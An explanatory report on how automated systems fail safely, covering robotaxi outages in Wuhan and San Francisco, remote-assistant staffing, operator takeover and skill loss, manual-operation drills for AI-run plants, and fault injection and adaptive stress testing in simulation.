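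On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its remedies, according to FintecDaily. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the cars could have driven to a safer place, or why only part of the fleet seems to have stopped.

The consequences lasted much longer than the outage. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan. China stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, which also affected Baidu's competitors (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). It began issuing licences again in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August, Apollo Go's cars reappeared in Wuhan's outer districts but not in the busy centre.

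If the account of the lost connection is right, each car detected a problem and stopped, as its designers had intended. Stopping passes the three-part test for the first second, but already looks like a poor choice after a minute on an expressway.

### San Francisco, July 2026: waiting until the battery is empty

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco for a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. When they tried to leave, dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stopped in the traffic. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove off when the congestion cleared but that others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow, though it would not say how many.

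A car waiting in a queue can move as soon as the queue does, but once its battery is empty, it blocks the road until a tow truck gets through the same queue to remove it. Waymo's cars had no fault that required them to stop, but they ran out of power while they waited.

A company can plan for a long stop by keeping some battery charge in reserve. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that some people were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 4 kilowatts while it stands still, and that it needs 3 kilowatt-hours to reach a charger. To stand still for three hours and then reach the charger, it would need a reserve of 15 kilowatt-hours.

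$$4\ \text{kW} \times 3\ \text{h} + 3\ \text{kWh} = 15\ \text{kWh}$$

A car with less than 15 kilowatt-hours in its battery should not enter the area. If it is already there, it should switch off the air conditioning when no one is inside and head for a place off the road while it can still move.

Waymo did not cause the whole jam. The head of the city transport agency's streets division said the network could not handle so many people. Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed it in a letter to the city, but more usefully noted that a few obstructions can affect the entire network where an area has few ways in and out. A line of stalled Waymos did block Edie Road, which links to a roundabout (Barmann, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, 2026). In a letter to the state, the mayor said that robotaxis got stuck in travel lanes and that the gridlock trapped shuttle buses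 (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

Many people also lost phone service that evening, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody has shown that the outage stopped the cars. But Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert, told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

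### One car and a thousand cars

Suppose that each of 1,000 robotaxis stops in its lane once every 1,000 hours and that a crew needs twenty minutes to clear it. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour, and other drivers go around it. If instead all 1,000 cars depend on one cloud service that fails once every 1,000 hours, the whole fleet stops at once about every six weeks. Each car still stops as often as before, so a safety record that counts stops per hour or per mile shows no difference.

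Simultaneous stops also last longer. With ten crews, 100 stopped cars take 200 minutes to clear, and the average car waits 110 minutes. If the chance that someone drives into a stopped car is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the expected number of collisions is

$$100 \times 110 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} = 1.1$$

The same 100 stops spread over a month would cause 0.2. The calculation is rough, because a complete jam slows the traffic and makes collisions less severe. On the other hand, it assumes the crews can reach every car, and it leaves out the ambulances and buses that cannot get past.

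Robotaxis can also block each other. The president of the San Francisco firefighters' union told KQED that they sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures of the December 2025 blackout, when more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Clearing them may mean moving particular cars first, which Smith suggests is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent.

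A fleet therefore needs its own degraded modes. The company can stop sending cars into an area when traffic there slows down, spread waiting cars over several streets, and keep the number in any one district low enough for its crews to clear. If ten crews each take twenty minutes per car and the target is to clear the district within an hour, the limit is 30 cars. The company can also use two phone networks, so that a single outage does not cut off every car.

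San Francisco imposed a limit of this kind for Fleet Week, a naval festival in October 2026. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers in parts of the northern waterfront, and that much of the Embarcadero was off limits. City officials said they had based the restrictions on "lessons learned" from 4 July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026). The president of the city's Board of Supervisors had wanted the state to consider banning Waymos altogether during major events. The smaller restriction keeps the service running elsewhere and applies before any car gets stuck. EVwire reports that the mayor also wants companies to show that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes and cope with unusually heavy demand.

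### Stopping when in doubt or continuing carefully

One argument for stopping is that it is simple. A car needs working brakes to stop, but to reach a parking space it also needs steering, sensors and a correct picture of the road, so engineers can verify a stop much more thoroughly. Stopping also limits the damage from faults that nobody has understood yet. If a car has lost contact with its company, an intruder may have caused that, and the company can no longer see what the car is doing or tell it to stop.

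The case for continuing is that a stopped car remains exposed for as long as it stands there. If *p* is the chance of a crash on the way to a safer place, *r* the chance per minute that someone hits the stopped car, and *T* the minutes until someone removes it, stopping is the better choice only when

$$p > rT$$

This treats all crashes as equally bad, which they are not. With *r* still at 1 in 10,000, a car with a broken camera might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on its way to the next side street. It should stop if help will come within ten minutes, and otherwise continue slowly. If the whole fleet has stopped and help will take two hours, stopping is twelve times as risky as continuing.

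A car that has lost only its cloud connection still has its sensors and brakes. If its chance of crashing on the way to the side street is 1 in 100,000, stopping in the lane becomes the worse choice after six seconds. A Chinese draft standard likewise requires a car to cope with lost communications by using its own systems. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, *p* was close to 1 because the person was already under the car, so no plausible waiting time would have justified moving.

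These probabilities are only illustrative, and no car can calculate them exactly. Designers can still decide in advance which faults leave the car fit to drive. If the car loses its connection, it should usually leave the road at the nearest suitable place and wait there, which also addresses the concern about driving on without supervision. If its brakes or steering are unreliable, or it has had a collision it cannot interpret, it should stop where it is. The right response to an unreliable camera is harder to decide because it depends on the other sensors, the road and how soon someone can come.

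Continuing to drive after a fault costs more, because the car needs backup sensors, steering and brakes that the fault hasn't damaged. A company that doesn't want to pay for these can restrict its cars to slow streets with plenty of places to stop, where simply stopping does little harm. FintecDaily describes Apollo Go's return to Wuhan as similarly limited, to suburban roads with simple conditions and little traffic.

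## People as the fallback: remote assistants and control-room operators

Most fallbacks eventually need a person. A robotaxi that has stopped in its lane, as many did in Wuhan, waits for a crew. A plant that has reverted to its old controllers needs an operator to decide what happens next. HSE's figure that an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten makes sense only if the operator has a fair chance of succeeding.

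Suppose the solvent tank's inlet valve jams open while the drain is shut. The level rises by 0.10 metres a minute, so an alarm at 9.5 metres leaves five minutes before the tank overflows. The operator needs ten minutes: one to notice the alarm, four to work out that the valve has jammed, and five to walk to the tank and close a hand valve. The alarm therefore has to sound by 9.0 metres, or by 8.9 to allow for sensor error.

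Those ten minutes are enough only if the screen shows the valve's real position. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light went out when the controls ordered a relief valve to close, even though the valve had stuck open. The operators did not realise this for more than two hours. The tank's operator must also be allowed to stop production without calling a manager, know where the hand valve is, and not be busy with several other alarms.

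### Why automation makes taking over harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the hardest tasks and the least practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. Someone who has only watched for months may overshoot and make the process swing back and forth, and then can't tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

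Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran processes by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An operator who has to take over from an AI within a minute must act on very little information.

Telling operators to watch more closely does not solve this, because nobody can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't work either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a growing fault. If the tank's drain pump is wearing out, for example, the AI may keep the level steady by closing the inlet a little more each week, so the level looks normal until the pump fails.

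Better displays can help somewhat. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring ground vehicles and aircraft rated their own awareness higher when they received touch signals as well as pictures, and their workload did not increase.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Otherwise, her advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the plant down by hand. If the plant needs a response within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable one exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures in between, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

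### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take back control from an automated car. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to start deliberately steering or braking after the car's request. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly but some take far longer, so a car that allows only the average time will not give slower drivers enough time to take over.

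Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The car would then have to detect whether the driver is watching the road or a film, and the review calls for more research before anyone relies on this approach.

Some cars give the driver far less time to take over than any of these studies would recommend. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. An average driver takes 2.72 seconds to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 76 metres in that time and 14 metres in half a second.

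Danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of ordinary trips in cars that steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. The researchers calculated the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch to manual driving rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

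This is a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active through the handover, but it doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if it had stayed on.

### Skills that fade

Airlines have worried about fading skills for decades, and the evidence is mixed. Werfelman (2015) describes an experiment led by Stephen Casner of NASA, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-eye skills were still good, even if they rarely practised, but they had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach, concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skills too. Because Casner's sample was small, hand skills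 probably do fade, though perhaps more slowly than mental ones.

Pilots who want to practise hand-flying may not get the chance. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes this to restrictive policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes, and reports that skills are fading even among instructors. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization found that many pilots rely too much on automation and are weak at hand-flying.

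There is less evidence about AI in particular. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known case, in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

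In a puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse after it was removed. This may be partly because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help. The number of requests mattered less than how much people had kept reasoning independently while the AI was available. Control-room staff could try to keep up their own reasoning by sometimes deciding what they would do before they look at the AI's recommendation.

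### San Francisco, December 2025: waiting for an answer

A robotaxi has no driver, so the people who serve as its fallback work in an office. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car that is uncertain how to proceed sends a question to a remote assistant and can accept or reject the advice. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks when it had far fewer cars. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a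 backlog.

The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the failures for some hours. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's regulator that requests began to surge at about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

During that hour the cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, according to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026). Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Earlier in the afternoon, firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews through.

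The city's 911 dispatchers were left on hold on a day when they received about 40% more calls than average. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One person spent 53 minutes on the line. The mayor said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. In a smaller, similar incident in June 2025, five calls to the hotline brought no effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

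Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, for example, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were parked out of traffic. The 96% figure doesn't reflect how long the cars were stopped, so a car that drives on after forty minutes counts the same as one that leaves after two. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

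Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him. It was cautious for each car to stop and request help, but Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after the assistants began to fall behind.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by urgency. These changes should help in another blackout, but they were less useful on 4 July 2026, when the signals worked and the cars got stuck in a crowd.

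San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Two weeks before the city filed this request, Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking to address. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) takes a middle course. Officials asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, but a written description cannot show whether anyone will answer the hotline. In August, the officials approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its trams, but the officials ruled that the objection belonged in other proceedings.

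### How many assistants are enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout had requested help at once, each assistant would have had about twelve cars waiting, with nobody left for other cities.

Whether one assistant for 43 cars is enough on a normal day depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their cars request help, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether any company has enough assistants.

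The senator's office also criticises Waymo for employing half of its assistants abroad, where they need only a local driving licence, and for the longer communication delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. Such delays matter when someone steers a car remotely, as Tesla's staff may do at up to 10 miles an hour. For a car waiting at a junction for advice, a quarter of a second is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

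In the office's most worrying example, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The incident casts doubt on every company's assurance that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A remote assistant should not be able to override a stop sign that the car can see.

The right ratio also depends on the job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones but control the missions of no more than three. Too little work can also be a problem. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* points out that a remote operator who gets few requests may become less alert.

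### A queue that takes 75 minutes to clear

Suppose a company has 20 assistants who take 40 seconds over each request, so that together they clear 30 a minute. Normally its cars send 10 requests a minute, and the assistants are busy only a third of the time. Then a blackout raises demand to 60 a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows to

$$(60 - 30) \times 30 = 900 \text{ requests}$$

The last car to join this queue waits 900 / 30 = 30 minutes. When demand drops back to 10 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 20 a minute, so the assistants need another 45 minutes to clear it. The average wait over the whole 75 minutes is 15 minutes.

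The company could have prepared in several ways:

| Change | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ten more assistants on every shift | 450 | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Twenty reserve staff join after ten minutes | 300 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Cars cross most dark signals without asking, so demand reaches only 20 a minute | almost none | almost none | none |
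| After ten minutes, one assistant answers for the whole blackout area | 300 | 5 minutes | none |

Adding ten assistants to every shift is expensive. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so the company would hire about 50 people who have little to do on most days. Reserves who already work for the company in other jobs are cheaper, but they must be at a desk within ten minutes and have practised recently.

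Letting cars proceed without asking an assistant would help most, but it would remove a human check. The company can judge how useful that check is by counting in its records how often an assistant's answer changed what the car was about to do. If that happens once in 100,000 requests, the check probably causes more danger through blocked junctions than it prevents. If it happens once in 100, the cars are not ready to cross alone. They could still move out of the lane before asking, which would make the queue for assistants much less harmful, though no shorter.

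A remote assistant can answer quickly for every car in an area at once because five out of six requests in the surge concern dark signals. But one mistake then becomes hundreds of wrong answers, a common-cause failure like those in shared sensors. The assistant should therefore confirm only that the signals in the area are out, and each car still has to check that its own junction is clear.

The last row of the table also depends on somebody noticing the surge quickly. If the assistant answers for the area after 25 minutes instead of ten, 750 cars will be waiting by then. An automatic alert like Waymo's is therefore worth having, and a company could also stop sending out new cars as soon as it sounds. Emergency services need a separate line with its own staff, because a first-come, first-served queue gives a Waymo in front of an ambulance the same priority as one in a quiet side street.

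Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a mathematical method for staffing remote centres when work arrives in large batches. It bases the number of assistants on the probability that work will exceed their capacity, not on average demand alone. They found that remote support needs substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. That is plausible even for the example's surge, when 40 assistants could keep up with 60 requests a minute. But a company that staffs for its average day would need only seven.

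### Running a plant without its AI

Grid operators prepare for the loss of a control room by keeping a second one elsewhere. Reliability rules in North America require the operators of the main grid to be able to switch to their backup within two hours and to test this every year. The backup protects against fire, flood or a cut cable, but not against a faulty AI if both control rooms use the same model, because one bad update could disable both. At least one control room therefore has to be able to work without the model.

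Staff then need practice in doing so. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. Some operators would welcome this. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. A crude simulator can teach how the plant behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. She also warned against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

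How often plant operators should practise is mostly guesswork, and the closest measurements come from medicine. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in defibrillation and in keeping a patient's airway open decline four to six months after training. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. These findings suggest that one drill a year is too few for anything people must do quickly, although running a distillation column takes different skills.

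Some people who work on AI safety want chemical plants to prove that staff can run them for 72 hours without AI, with the ordinary controllers, alarms and safety instrumented system still on. Each plant would write down in advance which signs require the AI to hand over control, such as failed sensors, valves that swing back and forth, or a suspected intruder. Console operators could switch the AI off without asking anyone. The plant would also measure whether its crews meet a set target, such as stable operation within 30 minutes. After a handover, the AI would return as an adviser and regain its authority only when engineers had found and fixed the cause.

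The cost depends on how the plant organises the drills. Suppose five crews work eight-hour shifts. A continuous 72-hour run covers nine shifts, so every crew can have a turn, but if the plant does this only once a year, the crews will have lost most of what they gained from the practice by the next run. Giving each crew three eight-hour drills a year takes 120 hours in total, or 1.4% of the year. The plant loses whatever the AI would have saved in that time, and it has to pay for training and perhaps for extra staff.

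A drill on a live plant can also cause an accident, because an unpractised crew may upset the process. Crews should start on a simulator, then move to the plant in calm conditions with an experienced operator beside them. If managers consider even that too dangerous, they cannot count on manual operation as a fallback and need a different one.

A 72-hour test would be a waste of money where the plant can simply shut down if its AI fails, as with a solvent tank that nothing else depends on. Shutting down is a poor answer for a waterworks, or for a plant where a shutdown and restart are themselves dangerous. The 72 hours is also arbitrary. The people running a plant should work out how long they would need to repair, retest and restart its AI, which might be an afternoon after a server crash and several weeks after a cyberattack.

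Nobody has measured a loss of skill among chemical operators who work with AI, so the case for the drills rests on evidence from pilots and doctors and on Bainbridge's reasoning. But few plants have used such systems for long, and most of their operators learned the job before the AI arrived, so any loss may not have appeared yet. Bainbridge had the same concern about the automation of her day, because the former manual operators who supervised it had skills that their successors would never acquire. A plant that wants an accurate result should include its newest operators in the drills and record how long the slowest crew takes.

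## Testing for failures in simulation and on test rigs

Drills show whether a crew can run the plant without its AI. Engineers also need to know whether the equipment will properly hand control to the crew or the backup controller when something breaks. They can find out most of this in simulation and on test rigs, where an overflow does no harm, before the AI controls anything real.

### Four stages before live operation

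Testing usually moves from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic, an order CISA recommends for AI in operational technology. Engineers start with simple tests that they can repeat quickly, then test on realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live plant.

Testers start with the AI alone. They feed the solvent tank's AI recorded level readings and check its commands. This can show that the AI misjudges certain levels, takes too long to answer, or crashes when a reading is missing. But the recorded levels don't change in response to the AI's commands. If the AI closes the inlet late, the level in a real tank ends up higher than in the recording, and the AI has to base its next decision on that higher level.

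The next step is to test the closed loop in simulation, where a simulated tank responds to every command and the safety filter, monitor and backup controller take part. This reveals errors that build up over time and safeguards that interfere with each other, such as a filter that lets the level rise towards 9.47 metres when the backup takes over at 9.45. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues point out in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) that failures can arise between parts that each work correctly. Their ship simulator joins separate models of the hull, machinery and rudder, and suppliers can contribute such models without revealing how they work. Engineers can simulate thousands of dangerous situations overnight, but they cannot find failures that depend on something the simulation leaves out.

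Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controllers to a simulated plant, which sends them the same electrical signals that sensors would. Engineers can then discover that one device sends a percentage while another expects metres, or that an overloaded processor delivers commands late. Because the controllers run at their normal speed, testing a thousand hours of operation takes six weeks. CISA suggests using virtual copies of the controllers to save time where physical effects don't matter.

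Finally, engineers test the full system with all its fallbacks, for example on the real tank filled with water. Suppose the inlet valve takes 55 seconds to close instead of the assumed 40. The level can rise another 0.025 metres in the extra 15 seconds, but the backup's takeover level of 9.45 metres left a margin of only 0.02 metres. In the worst case, the emergency system would shut the plant down even though the backup had worked. No simulation would have revealed this, because the engineers had set the closing time to 40 seconds. However, water may not foam as the solvent does, and no rig runs long enough to show rare failures. The AI should receive live data only after this stage, at first in shadow mode, where nothing carries out its commands.

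### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. A basic list for the tank could look like this:

| Fault | How testers cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Hold the AI's level reading at 6 metres while the tank fills | The backup, which has its own sensor, closes the inlet |
| Biased sensor | Make the backup's sensor read 0.3 metres too low | The emergency system may trip, but the tank does not overflow |
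| Delay | Deliver the AI's readings a minute late | The valve's controller rejects the outdated commands and closes the inlet |
| Lost network | Unplug the AI's cable while the inlet is open | The inlet starts to close after ten seconds |
| Stuck valve | Block the inlet valve half open | The emergency system shuts the second valve |
| Failed monitor | Stop the monitor, then in another test make it report "safe" at every level | The backup takes over in the first test, and the emergency system trips in the second |
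| Fault during the switch | Cut the backup's power just as it takes over | The valve's controller notices that commands have stopped and closes the inlet |

A monitor that is stuck reporting "safe" needs its own test, because a check that the program is still running would not detect the fault. Testers should also record the highest level in each run, because a tank that stops filling at 9.99 metres has only narrowly passed.

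Testers can easily leave out faults that occur during a switch between controllers, because the natural way to test is to start from steady operation and break one thing. During the switch, there may briefly be no controller in command, or two. Shifting the fault by a fraction of a second can change the result, so testers have to repeat the fault at many different moments.

The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Testing seven faults at ten starting levels and ten moments takes 700 runs, or about two weeks on a rig at half an hour each. Testing every pair of different faults at the same starting levels, with each fault occurring at any of the ten moments, takes 21,000 runs, or more than 14 months. It is sensible to run all the pairs in simulation and repeat the worst few dozen on the rig.

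### Searching for the most probable failure

A fault list contains only the faults somebody thought of. Many failures come from a series of small disturbances, none alarming by itself. Adaptive stress testing searches for such series automatically. A program takes the role of the environment and uses reinforcement learning to find which disturbances make the system fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most probable path to a failure, because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. For example, no driverless car can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment.

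At each time step *t* the simulator is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the program chooses a disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>*, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. A separate model gives the probability *p* of that disturbance in reality. The search then solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{\text{end}-1}} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{\text{end}} \in E$$

where *E* is the set of failures. Lee and colleagues turn this into a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. The actions here are the disturbances, and the simulator works out the next state. The reward is

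$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

*R<sub>E</sub>* is zero or a positive constant, and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The program can use *d* to check whether its runs are getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

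The reward uses logarithms because a learning program adds up its rewards, and adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the tank overflows after three disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10. This path has a probability of 0.001, and its natural logarithms add up to −6.9. Another path to an overflow needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and two with a probability of 1 in 2. Its probability is 0.000025 and its logarithms add up to −10.6, so the first path earns the program a higher reward.

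The penalty for ending a run without a failure has to be large enough to stop the program from learning to produce likely runs in which nothing happens. Three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 2, subtract only 2.1 from the total. If they leave the level one metre below the rim and *d* is that distance, it subtracts another 1. The total is then −3.1, which is higher than the −6.9 for the overflow (with *R<sub>E</sub>* at zero). Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, therefore add a large fixed penalty to every run without a failure. They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scenario, and that it can get stuck on one failure when a more probable one exists.

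### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their search controlled the simulator through its random seeds. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point. It spent most of its time on sequences that had earned high rewards, and some on sequences it had hardly tried.

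A failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, but took five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to later ones. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

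The encounters began with aircraft likely to come close, and the search then looked for manoeuvres that would defeat the system, so these figures are not collision rates. The encounters are useful for showing how the system fails. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the one told to climb started its climb from below the other. With three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two, and then none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew of that problem and were working on it.

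The researchers also ran the new system, ACAS X, alongside the old one, TCAS, and rewarded the search for making only one of them fail. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. This version of the method would suit a company that has retrained its AI and wants to know what got worse.

If the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Lee and colleagues say their method cannot determine which is true.

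### Failures that teach little

The most probable failure is often one that nobody could have prevented, and the search tends to find it repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. The ordinary search returned 25 failures, and in all of them the leading car had stopped and a pedestrian moved too close to it.

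The researchers then gave the search extra reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four the car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

Their other remedy is to count a collision only if the car has broken formal driving rules. In a test with one pedestrian, the car was blameless in most of the collisions the ordinary search found. When the reward included the rules, the car had behaved improperly in every collision found, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

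Rewarding variety seems safer than the other remedy. A search that ignores "unavoidable" failures relies on someone's definition of what the system should have avoided, and those failures can still be informative. If the tank's inlet and emergency valve both jam open, no controller can prevent an overflow, but the engineers may decide they need another way to stop the supply pump.

### Trucks and ships in 2026

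The method has spread from aircraft to cars and ships, and researchers have moved from finding any failure to finding varied ones, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Until recently, most tests of automated driving used simple academic controllers. For *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with Torc Robotics to test a commercial planner for driverless trucks. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

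| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The diffusion model is a generative program that repeatedly retrains on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, which kept repeating similar patterns, but its collisions were more varied and needed errors that were much less unusual. Of the nine that Warner and colleagues examined, four were physically unavoidable by the time of the crash and five were planner failures. For an engineer with a week, those five are probably more useful than hundreds of near-copies.

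The researchers reduced 300 of the copies to three typical error patterns, which caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. A company could keep such patterns as a permanent test for later versions of its planner.

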